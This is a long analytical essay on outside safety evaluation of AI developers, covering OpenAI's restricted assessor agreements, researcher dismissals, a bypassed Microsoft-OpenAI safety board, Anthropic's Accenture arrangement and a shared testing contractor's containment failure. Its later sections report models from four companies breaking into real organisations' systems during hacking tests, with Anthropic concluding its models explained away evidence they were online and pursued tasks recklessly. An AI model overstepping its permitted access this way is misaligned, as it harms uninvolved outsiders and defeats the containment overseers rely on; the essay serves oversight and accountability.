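OpenAI keeps much control over what Apollo sees. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable, which is welcome, but outsiders will find this hard to check, as with Anthropic's redactions. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

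METR has more freedom in its methods but a narrower scope. It will study one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. The study could fill one of the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation, since METR will be able to watch behaviour develop during training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. They have also agreed in principle on another, wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they were still discussing what it would cover.

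Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. It will use the test results, internal safety documents, and both public and unreleased models. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because these models can do harm without reaching a customer. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

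Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help to debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This is useful, but Goodfire will be more a specialist contractor than an auditor. If it helps to fix a model, someone else should judge whether the fix worked. Goodfire does seem to value its independence as a company, since thezvi cites a report that it turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion.

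### The attestation rule

Apollo agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in August. If the agreed period covers that week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI might confirm it despite the embarrassment. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to attest to something, but probably not what.

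A sensible reason for such a rule is that people misremember things and guess about work outside their own jobs. METR recognised this problem when it gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. An assessor should look for records before it publishes what it heard informally.

Apollo can't ask for an attestation without telling OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few employees have permission to talk to Apollo, their managers may be able to guess who said it. OpenAI chooses those employees, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and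 that they have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. This may work well for technical questions, but an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to use a channel that starts by notifying the company.

### How the terms compare with Altman's pledge

Altman's pledge matched Anthropic's offer of ongoing, employee-like access, but the November agreements fall short of that pledge on duration. Of the two with published lengths, one lasts four months and the other six weeks. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase and says that more embedded work will follow, but only at its invitation.

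The agreements also give assessors much narrower access than employees have. An employee who works on risk can usually follow a problem from one model to another, or from the test results to the argument about what to do with them. Apollo, METR and Transluce each have a defined subject and the materials OpenAI thinks that subject requires. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's reluctance is understandable, since Slack contains plenty of trivia and many secrets, but without it assessors will mostly see what employees wrote for the record.

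Von Arx also said that only two of the four seem to have real permission to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions of the agreements, in which it promises Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who can provide context. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots", which matters most for an assessor new to the company. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's description of the terms.

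None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is the most important omission. Checking this was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators in the proposal Altman endorsed. Transluce may come close to checking it in a second assessment, which it hopes to spend about eight weeks on in early 2027. That assessment is so far only a shared intention, but it would include information on how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

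OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work on advanced models, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson added that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why Altman promised employee-like access in September if OpenAI wasn't ready to provide it.

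### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, while OpenAI was negotiating with assessors, it announced that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three employees who had worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual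 property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in a public letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. In the statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never fired anyone for raising them, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups.

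Both sides describe a dispute that involved what employees shared with outsiders. OpenAI's earlier statement accused the three of mishandling information outside company procedures, including in work involving an external evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The two sides disagree about whether the sharing broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said what information it means. That may be fair to its former employees, but it prevents everyone else from judging the dispute.

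Outside evaluators have a problem whichever account is right. If the three did break the rules, their colleagues still don't know exactly what they did wrong, so the safest response is to tell outsiders as little as possible. If they didn't, the lesson for their colleagues is worse. Wang wrote that employees would now think working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. Employees could therefore share less with evaluators even if OpenAI never told them to keep quiet.

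Employees' silence would also be hard to detect. An evaluator notices when a company refuses to hand over a document, but not when an employee chooses not to mention that it exists. Suppose that five employees know about a problem and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 10 per cent, it falls to 41 per cent. If OpenAI also puts only two of the five on the approved list, and the other three stay away, it falls to 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but assessors would surely be less likely to hear about a problem if fewer employees spoke to them and each was more reluctant to mention it.

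Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, which is one of the four assessors, but the rules on talking to staff are what one would expect from a company that had just decided its employees were sharing too much.

### Retreat or useful start

Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all. The former employees are right about the terms. thezvi adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which called for less, and did not mention the September pledge.

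The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that assessors can finish narrow assessments. METR's six people at Anthropic can read almost anything but have time for only a small part of it. Apollo has six people for four claims, and readers of its reports will know what it looked at. OpenAI has also brought in four organisations with different skills, so it depends less on METR alone. Even Nathan Calvin, who called METR's part of the work "extremely narrow", considered the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good first step if broader ones follow.

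Broad access can help assessors act on a tip. Suppose a company has one serious hidden fault, which is equally likely to be in any of ten areas. A team that studies four areas thoroughly, and finds 80 per cent of the faults in them, has a 32 per cent chance of finding this one. If the team spread its time over all ten areas and found proportionately fewer faults in each, its chance would still be 32 per cent, so broad access alone gains nothing. But if an employee tells the team which area to examine, a team with broad access can put all its effort there and has at least an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault. A team confined to four areas still has only a 32 per cent chance, because the tip will usually concern an area it can't examine.

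Broad access and freedom to talk to staff are much more useful together than separately, and OpenAI has restricted both. An assessor with broad access can still do focused work. METR can choose a narrow question at Anthropic and switch if it finds something more urgent, whereas Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to change the agreement.

Narrow assessments are best at finding faults that OpenAI doesn't know about. Nobody is hiding those faults, so a skilled team with good data and enough time may well find them. For this purpose, Apollo's four months could be more valuable than a much longer stay by a team with no clear task. Narrow assessments are much worse at catching a company that breaks its promises, because OpenAI knows in advance which models, periods and questions the assessors will examine. Kleiman's targeted enforcement also left some violations unwatched, but the enforcer chose the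 targets, whereas OpenAI helped choose what its assessors would examine.

thezvi took some encouragement from OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, over time. This is a sign of openness, though publishing data is different from letting someone else decide what to look at. The agreements still to come will say more about whether OpenAI is building up to Altman's pledge or backing away from it, particularly METR's second assessment and Transluce's planned look at release decisions.

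## Business partners and rivals as safety checkers

METR has 25 technical staff, and every leading developer wants some of their time. Developers' business partners and rivals employ far more people, many of whom already work with advanced models. Leading developers have also turned to them for safety checks, though all these checkers had business interests of their own to protect. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint safety board, OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's models, and Anthropic has now chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator.

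### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built them into its own products. Microsoft had good reason to check each model carefully, because its customers would suffer if one misbehaved, but it also had good reason to want each model quickly.

In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how the two companies tried to manage this. In 2021, well before any government asked them to, they set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or any deployment in a product. Teams from the companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents covered attempts to make the model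 misbehave and, where appropriate, tests by third parties. The board's review also assessed what the model could do.

Microsoft then ran a separate review of each finished product, because it could add safeguards to the product that the model lacked. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had bypassed the board. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without users' knowledge or the board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice.

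OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to a Windows Central story about how such details might have contributed to Altman's temporary removal as OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's earlier statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't settle whether it approved the test, because the board could have reviewed the model before its 2023 public launch without having approved a test the year before. The companies may also have disagreed about whether a limited test in one country counted as a release.

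If the report is right, OpenAI urged caution, and Microsoft, which was supposed to provide a second opinion, went ahead anyway. Two partners can restrain each other only if the one that wants to wait can stop the other, and Microsoft already had both the model and the search engine. More staff would not have helped, because the consequence condition failed when Microsoft could act without the board's approval.

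The board also had no outside member who might have told the public about a breach. A company that exposes its partner's breach damages a relationship it depends on, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers. A regulator or a nonprofit evaluator would have had less to lose by speaking up.

It is unclear what became of the board. Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreements rely on four other organisations.

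### Testing a rival's models

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers. On 27 August 2025, they published the results of testing each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company used its own tests to check for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing, and abilities that could undermine safety tests or human oversight.

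| | Anthropic on OpenAI's models | OpenAI on Anthropic's Claude 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's own models, or better | Usually respected the order of priority among conflicting instructions; recognised their own uncertainty and avoided inaccurate statements |
| Poor results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved worryingly, especially over misuse | Did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training |
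| Mixed results | Models from both companies were sycophantic to some degree | Did especially well or especially badly on tests for scheming, depending on the test |

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, because these would have interfered with the tests. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how the model itself behaves, but it limits what the results show about the product. In ordinary use, the safeguards might have stopped a model that agreed to help with misuse in the test, and a model that did well might have had weak filters around it.

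The results also dated quickly. By the time they came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Each company said its new model had improved, but the other had not checked that claim in the exchange.

A company has several reasons to examine a rival's model closely. Finding a serious fault could win over some of the rival's customers. Its researchers also learn how their tests work on a model they didn't build. And an accident at one developer could lead to stricter rules for all of them. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic also wanted to help the field develop better alignment tests.

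The drawbacks for a company that tests a rival's model are less obvious. A good alignment researcher who spends a month on the test loses a month of work on the company's own model. If the researcher finds a fault and the rival fixes it, the company has helped improve a competing product. Companies can spare researchers most easily when nothing urgent is happening, so they are likely to be least available to test each other's models when several are rushing to release new ones. A company that assigned no staff to a difficult test would also lose very little, because outsiders would see only a shorter report.

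When two companies test each other's models, each can answer an unfair report with one of its own. This can keep both testers fair, but it could also lead them to go easy on each other, and a reader would find it hard to tell which had happened. The published results at least weren't all favorable. Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is probably the most credible of them, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to criticize those models.

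The larger weakness is limited access. The companies tested public models, and neither could watch the other's training or read its internal documents. It's hard to see how they ever could, since both have been wary of showing their secrets even to nonprofit evaluators, and a rival's employees would be much harder to trust. An exchange limited to public models would also have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

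OpenAI called the exchange a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". It is unclear whether the companies have repeated it. Both made pledges in September 2026 that rely on outside evaluators instead of each other.

### Accenture as an embedded evaluator

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt new technology. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

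Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. At that minimum rate, METR's $71 million in recent commitments would cover one company's share for just over four months. However, an expected investment is easier to abandon than a contract. The combined $2 billion is also meant to build capacity in the field, so it is not the price of evaluating Anthropic.

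Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that neither source exists yet. Anthropic was right to admit that paying its own evaluator is a problem, but the problem remains as long as it keeps paying. In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid reported many polluters as clean.

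The two companies were already close. In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture that helps clients use Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, its programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned to sell a joint product to heads of corporate technology, develop services for banks, hospitals and governments, and invest together in a centre for designing new ones.

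Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude. If Faculty reported publicly that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's own consultants would have to explain the report to the banks and hospitals they were selling Claude to.

Evaluators objected to this kind of relationship on the day of the announcement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that Hinton signed, states that organisations that embed evaluators in AI companies "should not have other significant commercial business with them". The letter does not name Accenture, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* made the connection. A joint business group seems unlikely to meet that condition.

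Some signatories also have a conflict of interest, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose employers could compete with Accenture for evaluation work. All of them signed in a personal capacity. The conflict is a reason to examine their argument carefully, but the argument seems right.

Anthropic's test is more lenient. In October, it said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists the other requirements as expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

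Accenture can reasonably claim to pass the financial part of this test. It has many other clients, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. The operational part is harder to pass because so many of its developers were to use Claude Code. They could presumably switch to another tool, but switching would be inconvenient.

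The letter's condition covers a case that Anthropic's may not. A company can do a lot of business with Anthropic and still survive losing it. But the people who run the joint business group might lose their jobs if Anthropic left, and they could put pressure on Faculty even if Accenture as a whole had little to fear.

### Anthropic's reasons for choosing Accenture

Anthropic's main stated reason is that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. Consultants who have installed Claude in a bank, for example, may know how staff get around its safeguards or which errors they miss. This knowledge is less useful for judging whether a model in training is learning to deceive its developers, which was a large part of what Amodei promised to let evaluators examine. Faculty would have to supply the expertise for that itself.

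Anthropic also doesn't intend to rely on Accenture alone. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects leading developers to use several evaluators at once. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which should make it less dependent on any one client but also means that Faculty's best people will have to divide their time.

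There is also a political case for using a variety of evaluators. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. Accenture's ties are very different from METR's, so someone who distrusts METR may still believe Accenture.

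By October, Anthropic had moved faster with METR than with its first choice, and was still working out Faculty's terms. If Faculty starts under the approval rule for new evaluators, Anthropic will have chosen the evaluator, paid it and approved what it publishes. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that "independence and transparency are critical", since evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. He is right, and such terms would make it hard for Faculty to show that it is independent or transparent.

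The commercial relationship changed again within weeks. The Financial Times reported in late October that Anthropic and the investment firm Hg were backing a new European consultancy, which would send AI advisers and engineers into companies. etailment's *Anthropic-Beratung* (2026) relays the report and notes that, until then, mainly Accenture had done this work for Anthropic. Accenture's shares fell more than 4 per cent. Neither company would comment. Hg has only about 100 AI specialists, but Anthropic had already set up a similar business in the United States mid-year, with a planned investment of $1.5 billion.

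Accenture's evaluators might feel freer to criticise Anthropic because the firm would have less business to protect, or its managers might try harder to keep the business that remained. Either way, readers would have a new reason to doubt the reports, because harsh ones could look like a competitor's revenge. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic invested in a consultancy to influence its evaluator. It had its own commercial plans, which would not have affected a checker with no other business.

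### What a larger staff is worth

Accenture's clearest advantage over METR is its size. If one in 100 of the 30,000 people it planned to train on Claude learned to evaluate models, it would have 300 evaluators, 12 times METR's technical staff. Even that share may be optimistic, because most of those people are learning to install Claude rather than to find its faults. Still, Accenture can hire and train many more people than METR can, and it could keep a team at Anthropic while sending others elsewhere in an emergency.

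In the earlier inspection game, the company skips its test with probability *c*/*v*, where *c* is the auditor's cost of an audit and *v* is its gain from catching a violation. For an overstretched nonprofit with a *c* of 4 and a *v* of 20, that was 20 per cent. Suppose a business partner has plenty of staff, which lowers *c* to 1, but would lose sales if it exposed a violation, which lowers *v*. The company skips the test less often when the partner audits it than when the nonprofit does, as long as the partner's *v* stays above 5. If *v* falls to 2, the company skips the test half the time.

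A partner's *c* may not be so low either, because Faculty's best people could probably earn Accenture large fees on other projects. A rival is in an even worse position, because its researchers are busy with its own models. Its *v* may be high, since exposing a fault could win it customers, but it will examine a competitor only when it can spare the researchers.

So far we have assumed that the checker reports what it catches. Suppose instead that a partner audits every time and misses nothing, but lets only one damaging finding in five reach the public. With the original gain of 10 and penalty of 50, the expected penalty is then 10, which just cancels the gain. If the partner suppresses any more than that, adding staff will not deter the company.

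Readers should also interpret a partner's report differently from a rival's. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious hidden problem. A partner exposes a real problem 20 per cent of the time and never invents one. A rival exposes a real problem 70 per cent of the time, but also alleges a problem in 30 per cent of cases where none exists.

| Checker | Chance of a problem after a clean report | Chance of a problem after a critical report |
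|---|---|---|
| Partner | 17% | 100% |
| Rival | 10% | 37% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the source of a report matters so much. A partner's criticism is alarming, but a clean report from a partner is barely reassuring. A rival's approval is informative, though its criticism deserves some suspicion. The reports a partner is able to publish will mostly be clean ones, from which readers learn the least.

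Partners are better suited to private advice. Accenture's clients would blame it if Claude failed in their hospitals, so Accenture has a strong reason to find such faults early and tell Anthropic. Microsoft had the same reason to run its own product review after the joint board's. This motive is strong for faults that paying customers would notice, but much weaker for dangers that mostly threaten other people, such as agents that escape from a developer's own computers. Those dangers were among Amodei's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators.

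Even a compromised checker can raise the chance of exposing a serious problem if others are working independently. Suppose METR has a 41 per cent chance of exposing one, as in the earlier example, and Accenture has a 20 per cent chance. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 53 per cent (1 − 0.59 × 0.8). This is the best argument for hiring Accenture alongside METR. The argument fails if Anthropic cites Accenture's larger team as a reason to admit fewer evaluators with no business to lose.

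## Irregular, a testing contractor shared by several AI companies

A second checker adds most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all hired the same contractor, Irregular, to test how well their models could hack. During 2026, a fault in its tests let models from all four companies break into outside organisations' systems.

The contractor was Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and the company says its work influenced the testing of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Nevo said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that it had 50 employees and also worked for governments.

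Irregular builds simulated company networks and asks a model to break into them, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developer switches off the filters that would block hacking in a released product, so the test is safe only if the simulated network has no unintended way out. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that one round involves at least thousands of simulations, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete them.

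### Four companies report the same fault

Anthropic was the first to find the fault in Irregular's tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Irregular had built the tests used in all six. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the break-ins, and nor had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

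Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then contacted other clients. OpenAI heard on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test (OpenAI, 2026). Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, and promised a full report once it had collected the facts.

Irregular told Google in late July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google informed the companies and the authorities but said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September. According to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*, Google argued that the intrusions had caused no damage and resembled a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their systems. The comparison is weak, because companies that run bug bounties have invited people to look. Google also said Gemini had stopped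 each time it recognised that a system was real.

| Company | Date of tests | How it found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | April or later | Own search, 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | From Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | Own search, August | 9 September |

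Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained the January incident. The company had asked METR to investigate, and collecting material for that investigation led it to the missed transcripts before METR had done any work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four.

### Who was responsible

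Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In August, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for a narrower mistake, giving a fictional target the same name as a real domain. In November, Lahav went further, saying that Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended and blaming human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

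Neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was. Irregular allows internet access in some tests because real attackers have it, so the two companies may have had different ideas about which tests it should isolate from the internet.

Anthropic could have caught the problem too. It admitted that checking the connection carefully before testing, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped, and said it would make repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which Irregular controlled.

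Lahav said the repair was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. But the first known incident was in January, so the fault or something like it went unnoticed for about six months.

Such incidents were hard to find by reading transcripts. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Reading 5,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take all 50 of its employees about two working days, which is most of the time it has for the whole job. Ten minutes is also optimistic, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Software can read faster, but Irregular points out that ordinary security monitors flag nearly everything in a hacking test as suspicious.

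Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts afterwards. If it had read a random tenth of them and recognised every problem, it would have had a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding at least one of the six bad runs. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been much easier.

Blaming the configuration suits the developers, because the alternative is to blame their models. Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one faulty test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four companies losing control of four models would raise concerns about what models can do. Anthropic took a similar view in July but had changed its mind by September, after running experiments. It concluded that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued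 their task recklessly. Irregular's mistake let the models reach strangers, but a better model would have stopped sooner. Anthropic's own tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### Four audits with one blind spot

Suppose each contractor has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in its tests in a given year. If four companies use four separate contractors, the chance that at least one company has faulty tests is 34 per cent, and the chance that all four do is one in 10,000. If they share a contractor, both chances are 10 per cent. Sharing makes a year with faulty tests less likely, but in such a year no company has a sound test to compare with the faulty ones.

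Sharing a contractor also makes agreement between test results less informative. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the latest models from all four companies have some dangerous hacking ability, and that a test misses it half the time but never raises a false alarm. If four unrelated testers find nothing, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If one tester uses the same test on all four models, and would miss the ability in all of them or none, it falls only to 11 per cent. A reader who treated four clean reports from Irregular as four independent opinions would be far too confident. The true figure would lie between these two, because the models differ and the companies also use other testers.

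This error probably had little effect on the hacking scores, since it changed so few runs, but it removed the containment that all four companies were relying on. Irregular says models from several customers targeted the same real domain, so one careless choice of name exposed an uninvolved outsider to several companies' models. An error in how Irregular scored its tests would be just as widely shared and much harder to discover, because it would leave no damage outside the test.

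Sharing a contractor helped the warning spread. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and OpenAI knew by Wednesday. If the two companies had used separate contractors, OpenAI might never have learned that it had a similar problem.

The public found out much later. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not tell him whether the fault had affected other clients, though it had already told Google. In its account a week later, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another five weeks. Irregular may have meant only the customers that planned to comment.

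Until September, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Anyone comparing developers in August would have thought Google's record was better than it was. Irregular knew about Google's lapse, but a contractor that handles secrets for competing clients can't easily correct the public's view of one of them. Even sharing transcripts with the labs required lawyers from all sides, according to Globes' *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*.

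Irregular also never published a total. It described the disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reported that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the difference matters to the organisations Irregular left out of its count.

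### Five weeks without outside tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its internal tests resumed after a brief pause. Outside testing of unreleased models took longer to restart but had resumed by 31 August, 39 days after the halt. Irregular also paused its evaluations for OpenAI.

Stopping the tests was responsible, since each further run might have harmed another uninvolved party. But Anthropic lost its outside cyber tests just after learning that its models had broken into real organisations, when it had most reason to want a second opinion. In 39 days, Irregular could have completed 13 three-day rounds of testing. Outsiders also have the fewest other ways to study unreleased models.

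Anthropic suspended all outside cyber tests of these models, including any by contractors with no known fault, because it could not yet tell whose environments were safe. Hiring more contractors would therefore not have solved this. Meanwhile, several of Irregular's clients needed answers from the same 50 people at once. That kind of demand leaves even an auditor that seems well staffed short of people.

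Anthropic didn't explain in either of its posts about the halt whether it would delay a model's release until outside tests resumed. If it would, a suspension slows the company down and gives it a reason to restart the tests quickly. Otherwise, an accident that halts testing can make it easier to release a model.

### Experience and repairs

Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and its relationships with them had grown stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it. There is a good argument for staying. Irregular has tested several generations of models from competing developers, and a new contractor would have to learn much of what Irregular already knows, probably by making its own mistakes. Fixing a fault at Irregular also protects all its clients at once. When Irregular learned of this fault, it told other clients within days and disabled the evaluation.

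Despite three years of experience, Irregular did not make sure that its sealed tests were actually sealed. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". The fault came to light because an unrelated attack at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look, not through a routine check. Without that attack, the tests might still be running with an open connection. The clients' loyalty is also weak evidence of quality, because few firms can do this work and the developers need someone to do it before each release.

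METR, by contrast, reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident, so METR's result is only provisional.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
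- Have the model try to escape the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- State what the model may and may not do, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment.
- Monitor each run live, and stop it and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds.

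Anthropic says it follows the same practices, and it has built software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The first rule has a drawback, because Lahav and Britain's AI Security Institute argue that some hacking abilities are best tested with controlled access to the live internet. The institute's own tests also led to unauthorised activity there. Anthropic will allow exceptions to the rule if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt test runs that go out of bounds.

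OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring, and how quickly each side reports an incident. Google worked with Irregular to revise its testing procedures, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*.

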